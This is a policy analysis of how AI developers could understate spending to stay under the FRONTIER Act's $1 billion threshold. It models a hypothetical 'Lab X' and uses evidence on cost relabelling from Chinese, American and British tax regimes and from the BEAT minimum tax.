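| The company's own chips, used for experiments | Yes, through depreciation | Yes, through depreciation | No | Yes, at purchase | Yes |
| A researcher in London | Yes | Yes, over fifteen years | No | Yes, in British statistics | Probably |
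| A share of the laboratory's rent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | If "attributable" |
| Routine fixes to a released model | No | Mostly no | No | No | Perhaps, as "modification" |
| The price of a start-up bought for its staff | Mostly no | Mostly no | No | No | Unclear |

The spending totals a company reports elsewhere, such as on its tax return, also limit how it can plausibly classify the same spending under AI rules. If Lab X claims the research credit on an engineer's wages, it has told the tax authority that she spends her time on experiments. It would then struggle to convince a court that those wages paid for customer support.

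### What "attributable" covers

The FRONTIER Act counts money "attributable to" AI development and related work, rather than using the established definitions. In *Braunstein v. Commissioner*, a 1963 tax case, the Supreme Court read the same phrase to mean "caused or generated by". Lab X rents offices, pays recruiters and buys electricity partly because it develops AI, so on that reading part of each expense would count, along with researchers and chips. Lab X's $1.6 billion budget leaves out these other expenses, so a strict regulator could arrive at a higher total than Lab X did.

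The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a model bill by Dean Ball (2025), proposed a narrower test a year before the FRONTIER Act. It uses the same threshold of $1 billion over 36 months but counts only spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research. It excludes general overhead and defines frontier research as work aimed at building broadly capable models, so Lab X's fraud-detection system would not count. It also counts only spending recognised under American accounting rules, which ties the figure to the company's books.

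"Predominantly" makes the test easier to apply but creates a notch in the definition. If an engineer divides her time between improving models and helping customers, her pay would count in full if she spent more than half her time on models and not at all if she spent less. Section 41 has a similar rule at 80 percent, above which all of an employee's wages qualify. The table gives the share of her pay that would count under each approach.

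| Time spent on development | Split by time | Research credit | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 percent | 45 percent | 45 percent | None |
| 60 percent | 60 percent | 60 percent | All |
| 85 percent | 85 percent | All | All |

A company could escape Ball's test by reorganising jobs so that many people spent just under half their time on development. It would gain less from this under the FRONTIER Act because, on a causal reading, if an employee spent 45 percent of their time on development, 45 percent of their pay would still count. However, the Act leaves the company to estimate that percentage.

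### Computers that train models and serve customers

Computing is harder to divide than staff time, because one cluster of chips can train models at night and process customers' requests during the day. Suppose Lab X rents such a cluster for $400 million in cash over 36 months. Training uses every chip for twelve hours each night, and customers' requests use a third of the chips, on average, during the other twelve hours.

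If Lab X splits the rent by the hours that chips were working, training accounts for three-quarters, or $300 million, which is the figure in its $1.6 billion budget. If it splits the rent by clock hours, regardless of how many chips were working, training accounts for half, or $200 million. Lab X could also count none of the rent as training by claiming that it needs the whole cluster for its busiest hour of customer traffic and would pay the same rent if the chips sat idle at night.

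The last argument is weak because Lab X could equally argue that it rented the cluster for training and that serving customers cost nothing extra. But there is no single correct way to divide a cost that two activities share, and either of the first two methods looks reasonable. By switching from working hours to clock hours, Lab X removes $100 million from its count without changing how it uses the chips.

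Large AI companies have to divide their computing in the same way, and they publish little about how they do it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated OpenAI's 2024 computing costs from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors. The reports listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed a two-year period and so estimated that OpenAI incurred $2 billion in research costs in 2024. It then combined research with training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them, and got $5 billion for research and development. The two-year assumption added $1 billion to that total, as much as the lower spending threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

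Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers. It derived the second figure from revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40 percent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, so a company with that revenue would lower its reported margin by one percentage point if it moved $45 million of shared computing costs from research to serving customers.

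Booking shared computing to customers lowers gross margin, which investors watch closely. If Lab X had revenue of $150 million a year, moving $100 million of computing to serving customers would cut its margin over the 36 months by 22 percentage points. A company raising money would rather book that computing as research. Under Ball's draft, a company that booked it to customers to stay under the threshold would have to accept the lower margin, because the threshold follows the published accounts. The FRONTIER Act does not tie the threshold to those accounts, so Lab X could use one split for its investors and another for its threshold. A regulator who obtained both would have good evidence against it.

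Published accounts don't always separate AI development from other spending. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November 2026. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic's expense for "compute and infrastructure" was $9.863 billion in the third quarter, and this line covers more than serving customers. The line describes what Anthropic bought rather than how it used the computing, so an outsider cannot calculate development spending from it.

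When one supplier provides computing for several purposes, how the cost is divided among them depends largely on the customer's own records. OpenAI's audited results for 2025, which became public through a journalist, included $34 billion of costs. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of this went to Microsoft, as did about 81 percent of the costs OpenAI assigned to its revenue.

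Alphabet is even harder to assess because its results by business put the development of its general AI models in a category called Alphabet-level activities, together with corporate costs such as finance and legal work. SpaceX, which owns xAI, uses its data centres for its own models and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The cost of the chips SpaceX rents out is a rental business cost, but it becomes AI development spending if SpaceX takes the chips back to train a model.

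### Failed experiments, synthetic data and the $6 million model

When people talk about what a model cost, they often mean the final training run, which produces the released version. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of those runs with three companies' total spending on computing for research.

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
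|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. The totals for the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they published before listing in Hong Kong, so they are more reliable than OpenAI's. The shares spent on final runs are rough because Denain and Wu had to estimate each run's cost from its size and an assumed price for chip time. Leaving out one family of video models cuts MiniMax's share to 12.2 percent. Even so, a law that counted only final runs would miss most of the spending.

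Failed experiments count as development under the FRONTIER Act, as they do under ASC 730, both tax definitions and the Frascati Manual. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, took a narrower approach in its 2024 guidelines on measuring training compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, criticised those guidelines for leaving out repeated computations and abandoned branches of a project. They proposed counting everything a developer spends on the technical work, including models it trained and then rejected.

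Their own definition of development, however, excludes staff and hardware purchases. For Lab X, that would remove $400 million in pay and $300 million in chips, leaving $900 million, which is below the threshold. A regulator could restore some of this by counting the value of using the chips, but a rule that is strict about experiments can still leave out the largest costs.

Synthetic data is training material that a developer makes by running an existing model. This is technically the same operation as answering a customer, and it may run on the same machines, so a system that automatically sorts jobs by type could record it as serving. Because its purpose is training, it should count as development spending under the Act. It is less clear how to classify the cost of serving free users. If Lab X keeps a free chatbot partly to collect conversations for its next model, some of the cost of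 running the chatbot is arguably development spending, though Lab X would have little reason to disclose this.

The best-known narrow cost figure in AI comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its December 2024 report on the DeepSeek-V3 model gave a training cost of about $5.6 million, based on roughly 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The arithmetic was correct, and the report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of the chips. Many readers nevertheless took it as the cost of creating the model.

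Casper and colleagues call the figure misleadingly low, mainly because it leaves out the cost of R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used to help train V3. In September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, but that figure leaves out the cost of the V3 base model that R1 started from. Both figures can be accurate for what they cover, but neither includes the full cost of the project.

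At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, Lab X's final runs would account for about $86 million of the $900 million it spends on rented and owned computing. It could truthfully announce an $86 million model while spending $1.6 billion on AI development. DeepSeek had no spending trigger to avoid, but its figure shows how easily an accurate number for one stage of the work can be mistaken for the total.

### Staff, shares and start-ups

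Lab X's $400 million staff budget pays for 200 people, at $2 million each over the 36 months. Fifty of them both improve models and help customers who use those models. If Lab X reclassifies all fifty as product support, the $100 million it spends on them no longer counts as spending on AI development.

The defensible amount is smaller, because if the fifty spend half their time on development, a split by time removes only $50 million. Some of their remaining work may also count, because the Act includes "modification". An engineer who retrains a model after a customer complains is both supporting a product and modifying a model. ASC 730 would probably exclude such a routine correction, so Lab X could cite that accounting rule to support its own definition of development, but the Act's wording is broader.

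For pay in shares, the amount can be unclear as well as the category. In published accounts, a company values shares when it grants them and spreads that cost over the years the employee must stay to keep them. Under the research credit, the relevant amount is usually the employee's taxable pay when she receives the shares. If a researcher's grant rises in value from $1 million to $4 million before she receives the shares, her employer could defend using either figure.

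Lab X might argue that neither counts, because a company that issues its own shares has not "paid or incurred" anything. This argument is weak, because Section 174 uses the same phrase and the tax authority's guidance on it includes share-based pay. The sums can be large. Anthropic's operating margin for the third quarter of 2026 was minus 3 percent, but its adjusted margin was 15 percent. Sacra explains that the adjusted figure leaves out share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. The gap is about $3.1 billion on revenue of $17.0 billion. About $2 billion of it was for matching donations, which leaves roughly $1 billion for share-based pay in one quarter.

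A company can also acquire researchers by buying their employer. Suppose Lab X pays $200 million for a start-up with twenty researchers and few assets. Accountants would record most of the price as goodwill, the amount paid above the value of the identifiable assets, and none of that goodwill would appear as research spending. If Lab X instead hired the same people and paid them $200 million to stay, the payments would be salaries and would count as spending on AI development.

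Because the Act disregards capitalisation, recording the price as an asset does not remove it from the spending that counts. Lab X could still argue that it bought a business, not research. Deals that combine a licence with hiring are harder to classify. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license technology from the chatbot company Character.AI and hired its founders. Part of such a payment is for AI development, but how much depends on how the parties value the licence, the people and the settlement of existing investors' shares.

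### Whether safety spending should count

The FRONTIER Act includes "security" and "evaluation" in its spending total. Casper and colleagues instead argue for exempting work that a developer does only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests or testing it for national security risks. They argue that counting this spending toward the threshold would discourage work that regulators want.

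The effect could be strong near the threshold. A company that has spent $995 million over 36 months might postpone $10 million of extra safety tests because they would take it over the threshold. If compliance costs $15 million a year, the guess used earlier for Lab X, running the tests would cost the company $25 million in the first year.

But the same $15 million would follow if the company spent the $10 million on more chips. Counting safety work treats it like any other spending. A company that wanted to stay below $1 billion would cut whatever it valued least, so the harm depends on how many companies value safety work least and how long they stay near the threshold. Lab X, at $1.6 billion, would be in the large tier whether or not it did the tests.

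An exemption for safety spending would also be easy to abuse, because much safety work has commercial value. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to help criminals and more pleasant for customers to use. Evaluations find dangerous abilities and also help a developer choose which version to release. Protecting a model's weights from theft protects both the public and the company's most valuable property. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which researchers call "safetywashing", and would require developers to justify each exemption in a report that an outsider could audit. Without such a report, each company would judge its own exemptions. If Lab X renamed a quarter of its staff as safety researchers, it would remove $100 million from its counted spending, the same amount as if it reclassified fifty engineers as product support.

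Legislators could count safety work as development spending and raise the threshold to offset the average effect. If developers typically spent 5 percent of their budgets on safety work, a threshold of about $1.05 billion would leave out roughly the same companies as a $1 billion threshold with an exemption for safety work, and nobody would have to decide which spending counts as safety work. Only an exemption would reward a company that spent 15 percent, but unless someone checks companies' claims, counting safety work is the better choice.

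### Who decides, and what Lab X can remove

Under the July text, the company makes the first, and possibly the only, decision about what is attributable to AI development. The registration form for large developers covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not spending. The ban on false statements applies to transparency reports about models. Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the Under Secretary's power to write rules "narrow". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute's blog, says the bill gives the government no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents from developers.

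The Attorney General could sue a company that acted as if it were below the threshold, and obtain its records through the lawsuit. A judge would decide what "attributable" means. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law, so even official guidance from the Under Secretary might not settle the question. The government would first need a reason to suspect the company, which is hard to find when the company reports no figure.

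Lab X therefore renames $100 million of staff as product support and books $100 million of shared computing to serving customers.

| Item | Full count | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $400 million | $300 million |
| Rented compute | $600 million | $500 million |
| Its own chips | $300 million | $300 million |
| Data, security and evaluation | $150 million | $150 million |
| Work by a partner laboratory | $150 million | $150 million |
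| **Total** | **$1,600 million** | **$1,400 million** |

Lab X has removed 12.5 percent of its spending from the count and is still $400 million over the threshold. It could defend its method for the $100 million computing reduction in court, but its method for only about half of the staff reduction. A company with the same mix of costs and a true total just under $1.14 billion could leave the large tier with these two changes alone.

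## What tax and research-credit data show about relabelling

Lab X removed 12.5 percent of its spending from the count by changing labels. The best evidence on whether real firms do this comes from tax data, because the category of a cost has long affected how much tax a company pays. Most tax studies look at companies that gain by reporting more research, whereas a company gains by reporting less under a spending trigger.

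### A tax cut for research in China

From 2008, China taxed most companies' profits at 25 percent but those of approved "high-tech" firms at only 15 percent. To qualify, a firm had to spend at least 3 percent of its sales on research if its sales were above 200 million yuan (about $30 million), 4 percent if it was medium-sized, and 6 percent if its sales were below 50 million yuan. It also had to employ enough graduates, sell "high-tech" products and pass a special audit.

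Suppose a firm has sales of 1 billion yuan, a profit of 100 million and research spending of 25 million. It is 5 million yuan short of the threshold of 3 percent of sales, and reaching it would cut the firm's yearly tax from 25 million yuan to about 15 million. The firm could spend another 5 million on research and still save money overall. If it instead relabelled 5 million yuan of office costs as research, it would keep almost the whole tax saving.

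*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses about 1.2 million tax records from manufacturing firms between 2008 and 2011. In 2011, firms bunched at exactly the 3, 4 and 6 percent thresholds, and each size group bunched only at its own. Large foreign-owned firms had low tax rates before 2008 and did not bunch then, but they began bunching at 3 percent after losing those rates. Among firms close enough to the threshold to respond, the tax cut raised reported research by 25 percent for large firms, 17 percent for medium ones and 10 percent for small ones.

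Chinese accounting rules made it possible to look for relabelling in these increases. The rules treat research as one part of "administrative expenses", alongside office salaries, business travel and office equipment. If a firm renames some of its office costs as research, its reported research rises and its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount. Those other expenses dropped sharply at each threshold. For large firms the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. No drop appeared when Chen and colleagues tested each size group at the other groups' thresholds.

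Because the test was a ratio to sales, firms could also have reached the threshold by under-reporting their sales, but there was no sign of this. One likely reason is that China's value-added tax gives the tax authority invoices from both sides of a sale. The same invoices make it hard to invent a research expense, but it is much easier to put a real, invoiced expense in a different category.

The drop in office costs does not by itself prove relabelling, because a firm might have cut its office budget to pay for more research, or started to record research it had overlooked. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm chooses between doing more research, relabelling and staying out of the scheme, and they fitted it to the large firms, which did more than 80 percent of all research. On average, 24.2 percent of the research that participating firms reported was relabelled,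 with 4.3 percent for a firm at the tenth percentile and 42.3 percent for one at the ninetieth. Real research also rose, by 16.4 percent for the median firm. The estimates hardly changed when Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop in office costs was genuine.

In this model, the expected penalty for relabelling is the chance of being caught multiplied by the punishment. For each yuan of reported research it equals (e^(ηδ) − 1)/η, where δ is the relabelled share and η measures how quickly the risk grows. The estimate of η from the full model is about 6.8, so the expected penalty is small for the first few percent and very large for large shares. If Lab X faced the same curve, its expected penalty for relabelling 37.5 percent of its spending, enough to reach the threshold, would be nearly nine times that for relabelling 12.5 percent. However, the curve comes from a scheme in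 which every participant underwent an audit, and the FRONTIER Act has no audit of spending.

Firms relabelled more when they had more to gain. In a simulated scheme with a 6 percent threshold, lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points. But at least half of the large firms that could have joined the real scheme did not, probably because they could not meet its other conditions or found certification too expensive, whereas staying below an AI spending trigger requires no certificate.

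### The American research credit

The United States also rewards companies for reporting research, but without a threshold to cross. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) describes research as the most favoured type of investment in the federal tax code. A company may choose between a 20 percent credit and a simpler 14 percent credit, each applied to qualifying research spending above a base amount.

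Economists have worried since the 1980s that companies relabel ordinary costs to claim research tax incentives, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, raised the problem in 2009. US corporate tax records show that firms respond to the research credit largely by increasing the kinds of spending it counts, chiefly wages and supplies. This response is hard to interpret because it could reflect a real change in research or only a change in labelling. A company might move money from research that does not qualify to research that does, or its tax advisers might classify more of its engineers' existing hours as experiments. Both would raise qualifying spending by more than total research.

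The American evidence on relabelling is weaker than the Chinese evidence. The US credit grows with each extra dollar, so researchers have no single point at which to look for a sudden fall in the costs that firms might be relabelling. The American evidence does suggest that how much qualifying research a company finds depends partly on how hard it looks. Lab X could use the same discretion to ask its advisers to find as little AI development as possible.

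### Error and fraud in British research relief

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, checked individual claims for research relief, so its figures measure how often companies get the boundary wrong. *HMRC*, an article by the accountancy body ICAEW, reports that companies made 43,665 claims worth £4 billion in 2015–16 and 89,300 claims worth £6.6 billion in 2020–21. HMRC sorted all of these claims by risk but could examine only a limited number in detail.

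After HMRC began to open enquiries into claims chosen at random, its estimate of losses to error and fraud in R&D tax relief for 2020–21 more than tripled. The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023) reported that the figure rose from £336 million to £1.13 billion. HMRC first put losses for 2021–22 at £469 million, or 4.9 percent of the relief, according to International Tax Review's *HMRC sends ‘nudge’ letters to 2,000 companies over R&D tax fraud*. It later raised that figure to £1.34 billion, or 17.6 percent.

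| Tax year | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | £336 million | £1.13 billion (16.7 percent) |
| 2021–22 | £469 million (4.9 percent) | £1.34 billion (17.6 percent) |
| 2022–23 | | £759 million (9.9 percent) |
| 2023–24 | | £601 million |
| 2024–25 | | About 5.3 percent |
| 2025–26 | | About 5.3 percent |

Around half of the claims in the random sample contained a mistake, but fewer than one in ten showed signs of fraud, according to *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (2026), a blog post that summarises HMRC's findings. HMRC uses "error and fraud" for everything from honest mistakes to deliberate cheating. One common error it gives is claiming for spending that was not part of qualifying research, and a company would dispute the same boundary under an AI spending trigger. Some claims were much further from qualifying, and the blog post mentions one based on footballers'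 wages.

Small companies caused most of the losses. Tax Policy Associates' *The UK has lost up to £10bn in the R&D tax relief* (2024) used an error rate of 25.8 percent for the small-company scheme and 4.6 percent for the scheme that larger companies use. An AI company that spends $1 billion is more like the larger companies, so one might expect it to make few outright errors. But HMRC counts only claims that it can show to be wrong. A large company with good advisers may take the most favourable defensible view of every engineer's time, and the 4.6 percent would not include that.

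HMRC then doubled the number of staff working on research claims, set up an anti-abuse unit in July 2022 and sent letters urging companies to review past claims. BDO's *R&D tax enquiries* says HMRC now checks 20 percent of claims before it pays them. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) reported that claims by small companies fell by about 23 percent, and that error and fraud fell to 9.9 percent of the relief in 2022–23. Azets' *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26* gives the latest rate as about 5.3 percent. That would be a little over £400 million of the roughly £8.0 billion that the relief cost in 2025–26.

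The government also changed the rules during these years, so the checks probably do not account for the whole fall. The most recent figures could also be revised upward, since HMRC's early estimates have been badly wrong before. The National Audit Office still qualifies its opinion in *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts* because of error and fraud in research relief. Even so, the fall from 17.6 to about 5 percent is large and suggests that companies report more carefully when they expect to be checked.

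The tripling after random checks also matters for AI law, because an authority that inspects only suspicious returns will underestimate how many of the others are wrong. HMRC had returns to inspect because a company has to file a claim to get its money, but under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a company that considers itself below the spending threshold files nothing.

### A minimum tax that companies avoided by renaming payments

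Research incentives in China, the United States and Britain give companies a reason to overstate their research, while the base erosion and anti-abuse tax (BEAT) encourages them to move costs out of a category that the law counts. Congress created BEAT in 2017 to stop multinationals from shifting profits abroad. For example, an American company can pay its Irish subsidiary to use a patent, deduct the payment from its American profits, and have the money taxed in Ireland at a lower rate.

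The tax applies only to corporations that average at least $500 million a year in gross receipts over three years and whose payments to foreign affiliates make up at least 3 percent of their deductions, or 2 percent for certain banks and securities dealers. A company that meets both tests adds those payments back to its taxable income and multiplies the total by the BEAT rate, which is 10.5 percent from 2026. If the result is higher than its ordinary tax bill, it also pays the difference.

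Suppose a company has $100 million of taxable income after deducting $200 million of royalties to a foreign subsidiary. Its ordinary tax, at 21 percent, is $21 million. The base erosion and anti-abuse tax (BEAT) adds the royalties back, giving $300 million, and sets a minimum tax of 10.5 percent of that, or $31.5 million, so the company owes an extra $10.5 million. However, BEAT does not add back payments that are part of the cost of goods sold, meaning the cost of making or buying what a company sells. If the company can treat the royalties as part of that cost, its minimum tax falls to $10.5 million. That is less than its ordinary tax, so it owes nothing extra, even though it pays the same royalties to the same subsidiary.

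Companies can often relabel spending lawfully. Tax law defines the cost of goods sold broadly enough to include some royalties and management fees, and before 2018 companies had little reason to care which line they reported them on.

Kelley, Lewellen and colleagues (2023), in *Just BEAT it*, tested whether companies changed how they classified payments once this affected their tax. They could not see the American parents' separate accounts, so they used those of the foreign subsidiaries that received the payments. When a parent records a royalty as an ordinary expense, its subsidiary usually records it as "other income". When the parent moves the royalty to the cost of goods sold, the subsidiary records it as sales. If many parents reclassified payments in 2018, their subsidiaries' recorded sales should have jumped without any extra business.

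The study used the accounts of 24,982 subsidiaries in 48 countries from 2011 to 2018. Sales growth fell almost everywhere in 2018, so the study compared the size of the fall in four groups. Growth fell by 6.1 percentage points among subsidiaries of American companies above BEAT's $500 million size test, and by 8.7 points among subsidiaries of smaller American companies. Among subsidiaries of companies based in other rich countries, it fell by 7.6 points in both size groups. After adjusting for country, industry and company, the estimated effect of BEAT was 6.8 percentage points of sales growth.

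Renaming a royalty does not make a subsidiary more profitable, and Kelley and colleagues also found no change in profit growth. Profit as a share of sales fell, as expected if sales rose only on paper. The effect was much larger among subsidiaries in places that companies use for tax planning, such as Ireland and Singapore.

The companies in the sample saved an estimated $6 billion in American tax in 2018. This is that year's 5 percent rate multiplied by 6.8 percent of the average subsidiary's $176 million in sales and by 9,944 subsidiaries. The range around the 6.8 percent is wide, from about 1 to about 13 percent, so the true saving could be far smaller or about twice as large. The result also weakens when the data include 2019. The comparison with foreign companies is no longer statistically significant, and the comparison among American companies is significant only at a looser standard.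 Some weakening is natural, because a one-off change of label raises sales growth only in the year it happens.

The study sorted companies by the size test because outsiders cannot see the 3 percent ratio, so it can't show whether companies bunched just below 3 percent. A company that stayed above the ratio would still have saved tax by reclassifying some of its payments, and the data can't distinguish it from a company that reclassified payments to get below 3 percent.

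Companies near the 3 percent ratio also have an official way to stay under it. McDermott Will & Emery's *Government Releases 2nd Tranche of Final Regulations on BEAT* explains that a small extra deduction can take a company over 3 percent and expose all of its payments to the tax. The 2020 rules therefore let a company give up individual deductions. A company with $1 billion of deductions, of which $31 million went to foreign affiliates, has a ratio of 3.1 percent. If it gives up $1.1 million of the affiliate deductions, the ratio drops just below 3 percent, and at a 21 percent rate this costs it about $231,000 in ordinary tax. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 8991* (2026), the company reports the amount on its BEAT form, so the tax authority can see how it stayed under 3 percent.

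### How far the findings carry over to AI

There is strong evidence that companies can move costs from one category to another. Chinese manufacturers relabelled office costs as research, American multinationals relabelled royalties as production costs, and about half of the British research-credit claims that HMRC sampled misclassified something. In China and Britain, the boundary was between research and other spending. The boundary between development and product work at an AI company is at least as loose, since the same engineers and chips do both.

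Companies are also well known to move costs for modest gains. Kelley and colleagues estimate that the average affected multinational saved between $1.2 million and $15.8 million in tax for 2018. The earlier guess for what the FRONTIER Act's duties would cost Lab X, $15 million a year, is near the top of that range. But tax savings are certain, and a company may mind a safety framework less than a tax bill of the same size.

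The credit studies are weakest as evidence about the direction of misreporting. Research credits reward a company for reporting more spending, while an AI spending trigger would reward it for reporting less. The studies show that the boundary of what counts as research is flexible, but they don't establish that AI companies would understate their development spending. Chinese manufacturers overstated their research, and an AI company that did the same would pass the threshold sooner.

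BEAT is a closer analogy because a company gains by taking costs out of the counted category. A multinational moves royalties into the cost of goods sold, much as Lab X books shared computing as the cost of serving customers. But BEAT involves payments between two companies under common ownership, each with its own accounts, so a change also shows up in the subsidiary's sales. When Lab X renames an engineer's hours, nobody outside the company records a matching entry.

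From 2022 to 2024, American tax law gave companies a reason to understate their research spending. They had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years, while they could deduct most ordinary expenses at once. A company that spent $10 million on research could deduct only $1 million of it in the first year, so labelling the money as research raised that year's tax by up to $1.9 million. A drop in reported research spending in those years would still be hard to interpret, because the rule also made real research more expensive, and some companies may have done less of it.

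A firm that moves costs out of research also needs another category to put them in. A Chinese manufacturer had a large pool of office costs to draw on. An AI laboratory that does little except train models has few other categories, and one with no customers can't claim that its chips were serving them. The companies best able to relabel downwards are those with an established product, and the biggest of those are far above any threshold. Lab X, with perhaps $150 million of revenue a year, has enough customers to plausibly claim that some of its costs went to serving them.

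The Chinese figures give a rough idea of scale, if companies would hide costs as readily as those manufacturers inflated theirs. At the average share of 24.2 percent, Lab X would report about $1.21 billion and remain in the large tier, but a company with a true total of up to about $1.32 billion could leave it. At the ninetieth percentile, 42.3 percent, Lab X would report about $920 million and leave the large tier. The 12.5 percent that Lab X relabels is well within the range that Chen and colleagues found.

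Enforcement could make these shares smaller or larger. Chen and colleagues calculated that a threshold can limit relabelling better than an ordinary credit, because the authorities can concentrate on the few firms that apply. Very few AI companies are near $1 billion, so a regulator could in principle examine them all. But Chinese firms had to apply for their tax cut, while an AI company would gain by not coming forward.

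### What would discourage under-reporting

An AI company would have several incentives to report more development spending, and the research credit is the easiest to measure. Under the simpler version of the credit, a company gets 14 percent of the amount by which its qualifying research spending exceeds half its average for the previous three years. If its spending is steady, that comes to about 7 percent of the total.

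If Lab X had to use the same classification for the tax authority and the AI regulator, it would have to reclassify about $600 million for both to leave the large tier. If all of that qualified for the research credit, Lab X would lose about $42 million in credits over 36 months. It would save $45 million in compliance costs over the same period, on the earlier guess of $15 million a year. After spending $9 million to rearrange its accounts, it would be $6 million worse off. A laboratory whose research spending is growing fast would lose more credit, since its past average spending would be low compared with its current spending.

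However, the law does not require the spending a company claims for the credit to match the development spending it reports. If Lab X claimed the full credit and also reported low development spending, it would save $36 million. Many young laboratories make losses and owe no income tax, so the credit is worth little to them until they become profitable. The credit is therefore a weak restraint on the companies most likely to be near $1 billion.

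Investors may also prefer high research spending because it suggests future growth. Like their concern with gross margin, this preference affects only the published accounts, which the FRONTIER Act does not use.

Auditors check the research line in a company's accounts against accounting standards, but have no duty to check a total the company calculates for a different law. Even so, reclassification seemed to cause some trouble in the BEAT study. After 2018, affected companies announced their earnings about three days later than before, relative to other companies, set aside more money in case the tax authority challenged them, and were somewhat more likely to report a weakness in their internal controls. The evidence for some of these effects is thin. On average, the trouble did not stop companies from reclassifying.

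Describing its spending one way to the tax authority and another way to the Commerce Department would hurt Lab X in court, but officials would have trouble finding the conflict. American law keeps tax returns confidential, so officials enforcing the FRONTIER Act could not simply look up Lab X's research-credit claim.

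## When spending is counted

Lab X can record the $300 million it spent on its own chips as one payment or as five yearly charges, and under a different contract it would record the spending as rent. Lab X still reports $1,400 million after relabelling, so the chips are an obvious way to reduce the total further. It can accept that the chips are for AI development and argue only that some of the money belongs to a later period.

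### One purchase, several dates

American accounting rules require Lab X to capitalise the chips because it will use them for years. The company therefore charges their $300 million price against profit gradually, as depreciation, which is $60 million a year if spread evenly over five years. The cash flow statement shows the whole $300 million when the company pays. The tax return can differ from both, because since 2025 American companies can usually deduct the full price of such equipment in the year they start using it.

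Suppose Lab X bought the chips on the first day of its 36-month period. If the law counts only depreciation, three of the five yearly charges fall inside the period, so $180 million of the purchase counts and $120 million does not. The reported total drops from $1,400 million to $1,280 million, and no auditor would object, because Lab X has followed the accounting rules.

The charge also depends on how long managers expect the chips to last. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five. Lab X's charge over 36 months would be $225 million with a four-year life and $150 million with a six-year life. Ball's 2025 model bill, which counts spending recognised under American accounting rules, could be read as counting only these charges.

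### Renting from outside investors

Lab X could also have rented the chips. Suppose a group of investors buys them for $300 million and charges Lab X $75 million a year for five years, which repays the investors with about 8 percent annual interest. Over 36 months, Lab X pays $225 million, $75 million less than the purchase price.

Accounting rules divide leases into two types. If a lease covers most of an asset's useful life, it is a finance lease, and the tenant records it much like a purchase made with borrowed money. If the lease is short compared with the asset's life, it is usually an operating lease, and the tenant records the rent as an expense spread evenly over the term. In both cases the tenant records a debt on its balance sheet, but only for the rent due during the agreed term.

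The largest AI companies now build data centres that outside investors own and lease to them. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to build its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. The venture expected to spend about $27 billion on buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not on chips. Blue Owl's funds took 80 percent and Meta kept 20 percent. Meta agreed to rent the whole campus for four years from completion, with options to extend.

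Meta classified the contracts as operating leases and did not consolidate the venture, so the venture's buildings and debts stay off Meta's balance sheet. To reassure the investors, Meta guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first sixteen years of operation. If Meta leaves early and the campus has lost value, it may owe a capped payment. A tenant records a debt for such a guarantee only when it thinks it will probably have to pay.

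A laboratory near a spending threshold could use the same structure. Until the building opened, it would count no rent, and the only construction spending it would count is the money it put into the venture. Investors can finance chips in the same way. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI was arranging a $20 billion investment vehicle that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for five years.

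### Three prices for one training run

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) shows most clearly how much these choices can change the cost of a single model. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated the amortised cost of a training run, meaning the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up. They multiplied the hours that chips spent on training by a depreciated hourly cost, then added 23 percent for the network connecting the chips, and the cost of electricity. They also priced the same runs at what a cloud provider would charge.

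Training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $40 million on an amortised basis and about $78 million at cloud prices. Buying the chips and network cost about $800 million. The cloud price is higher than the amortised cost because it also covers the provider's buildings, staff, idle machines and profit. The purchase price is higher still because the chips last for years, while training used them for only months.

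The dollar figures are out of date, but the choice of method still matters. Halving the price that Denain and Wu assumed for chip time would halve their estimate of the share of MiniMax's and Z.ai's budgets that went to final training runs.

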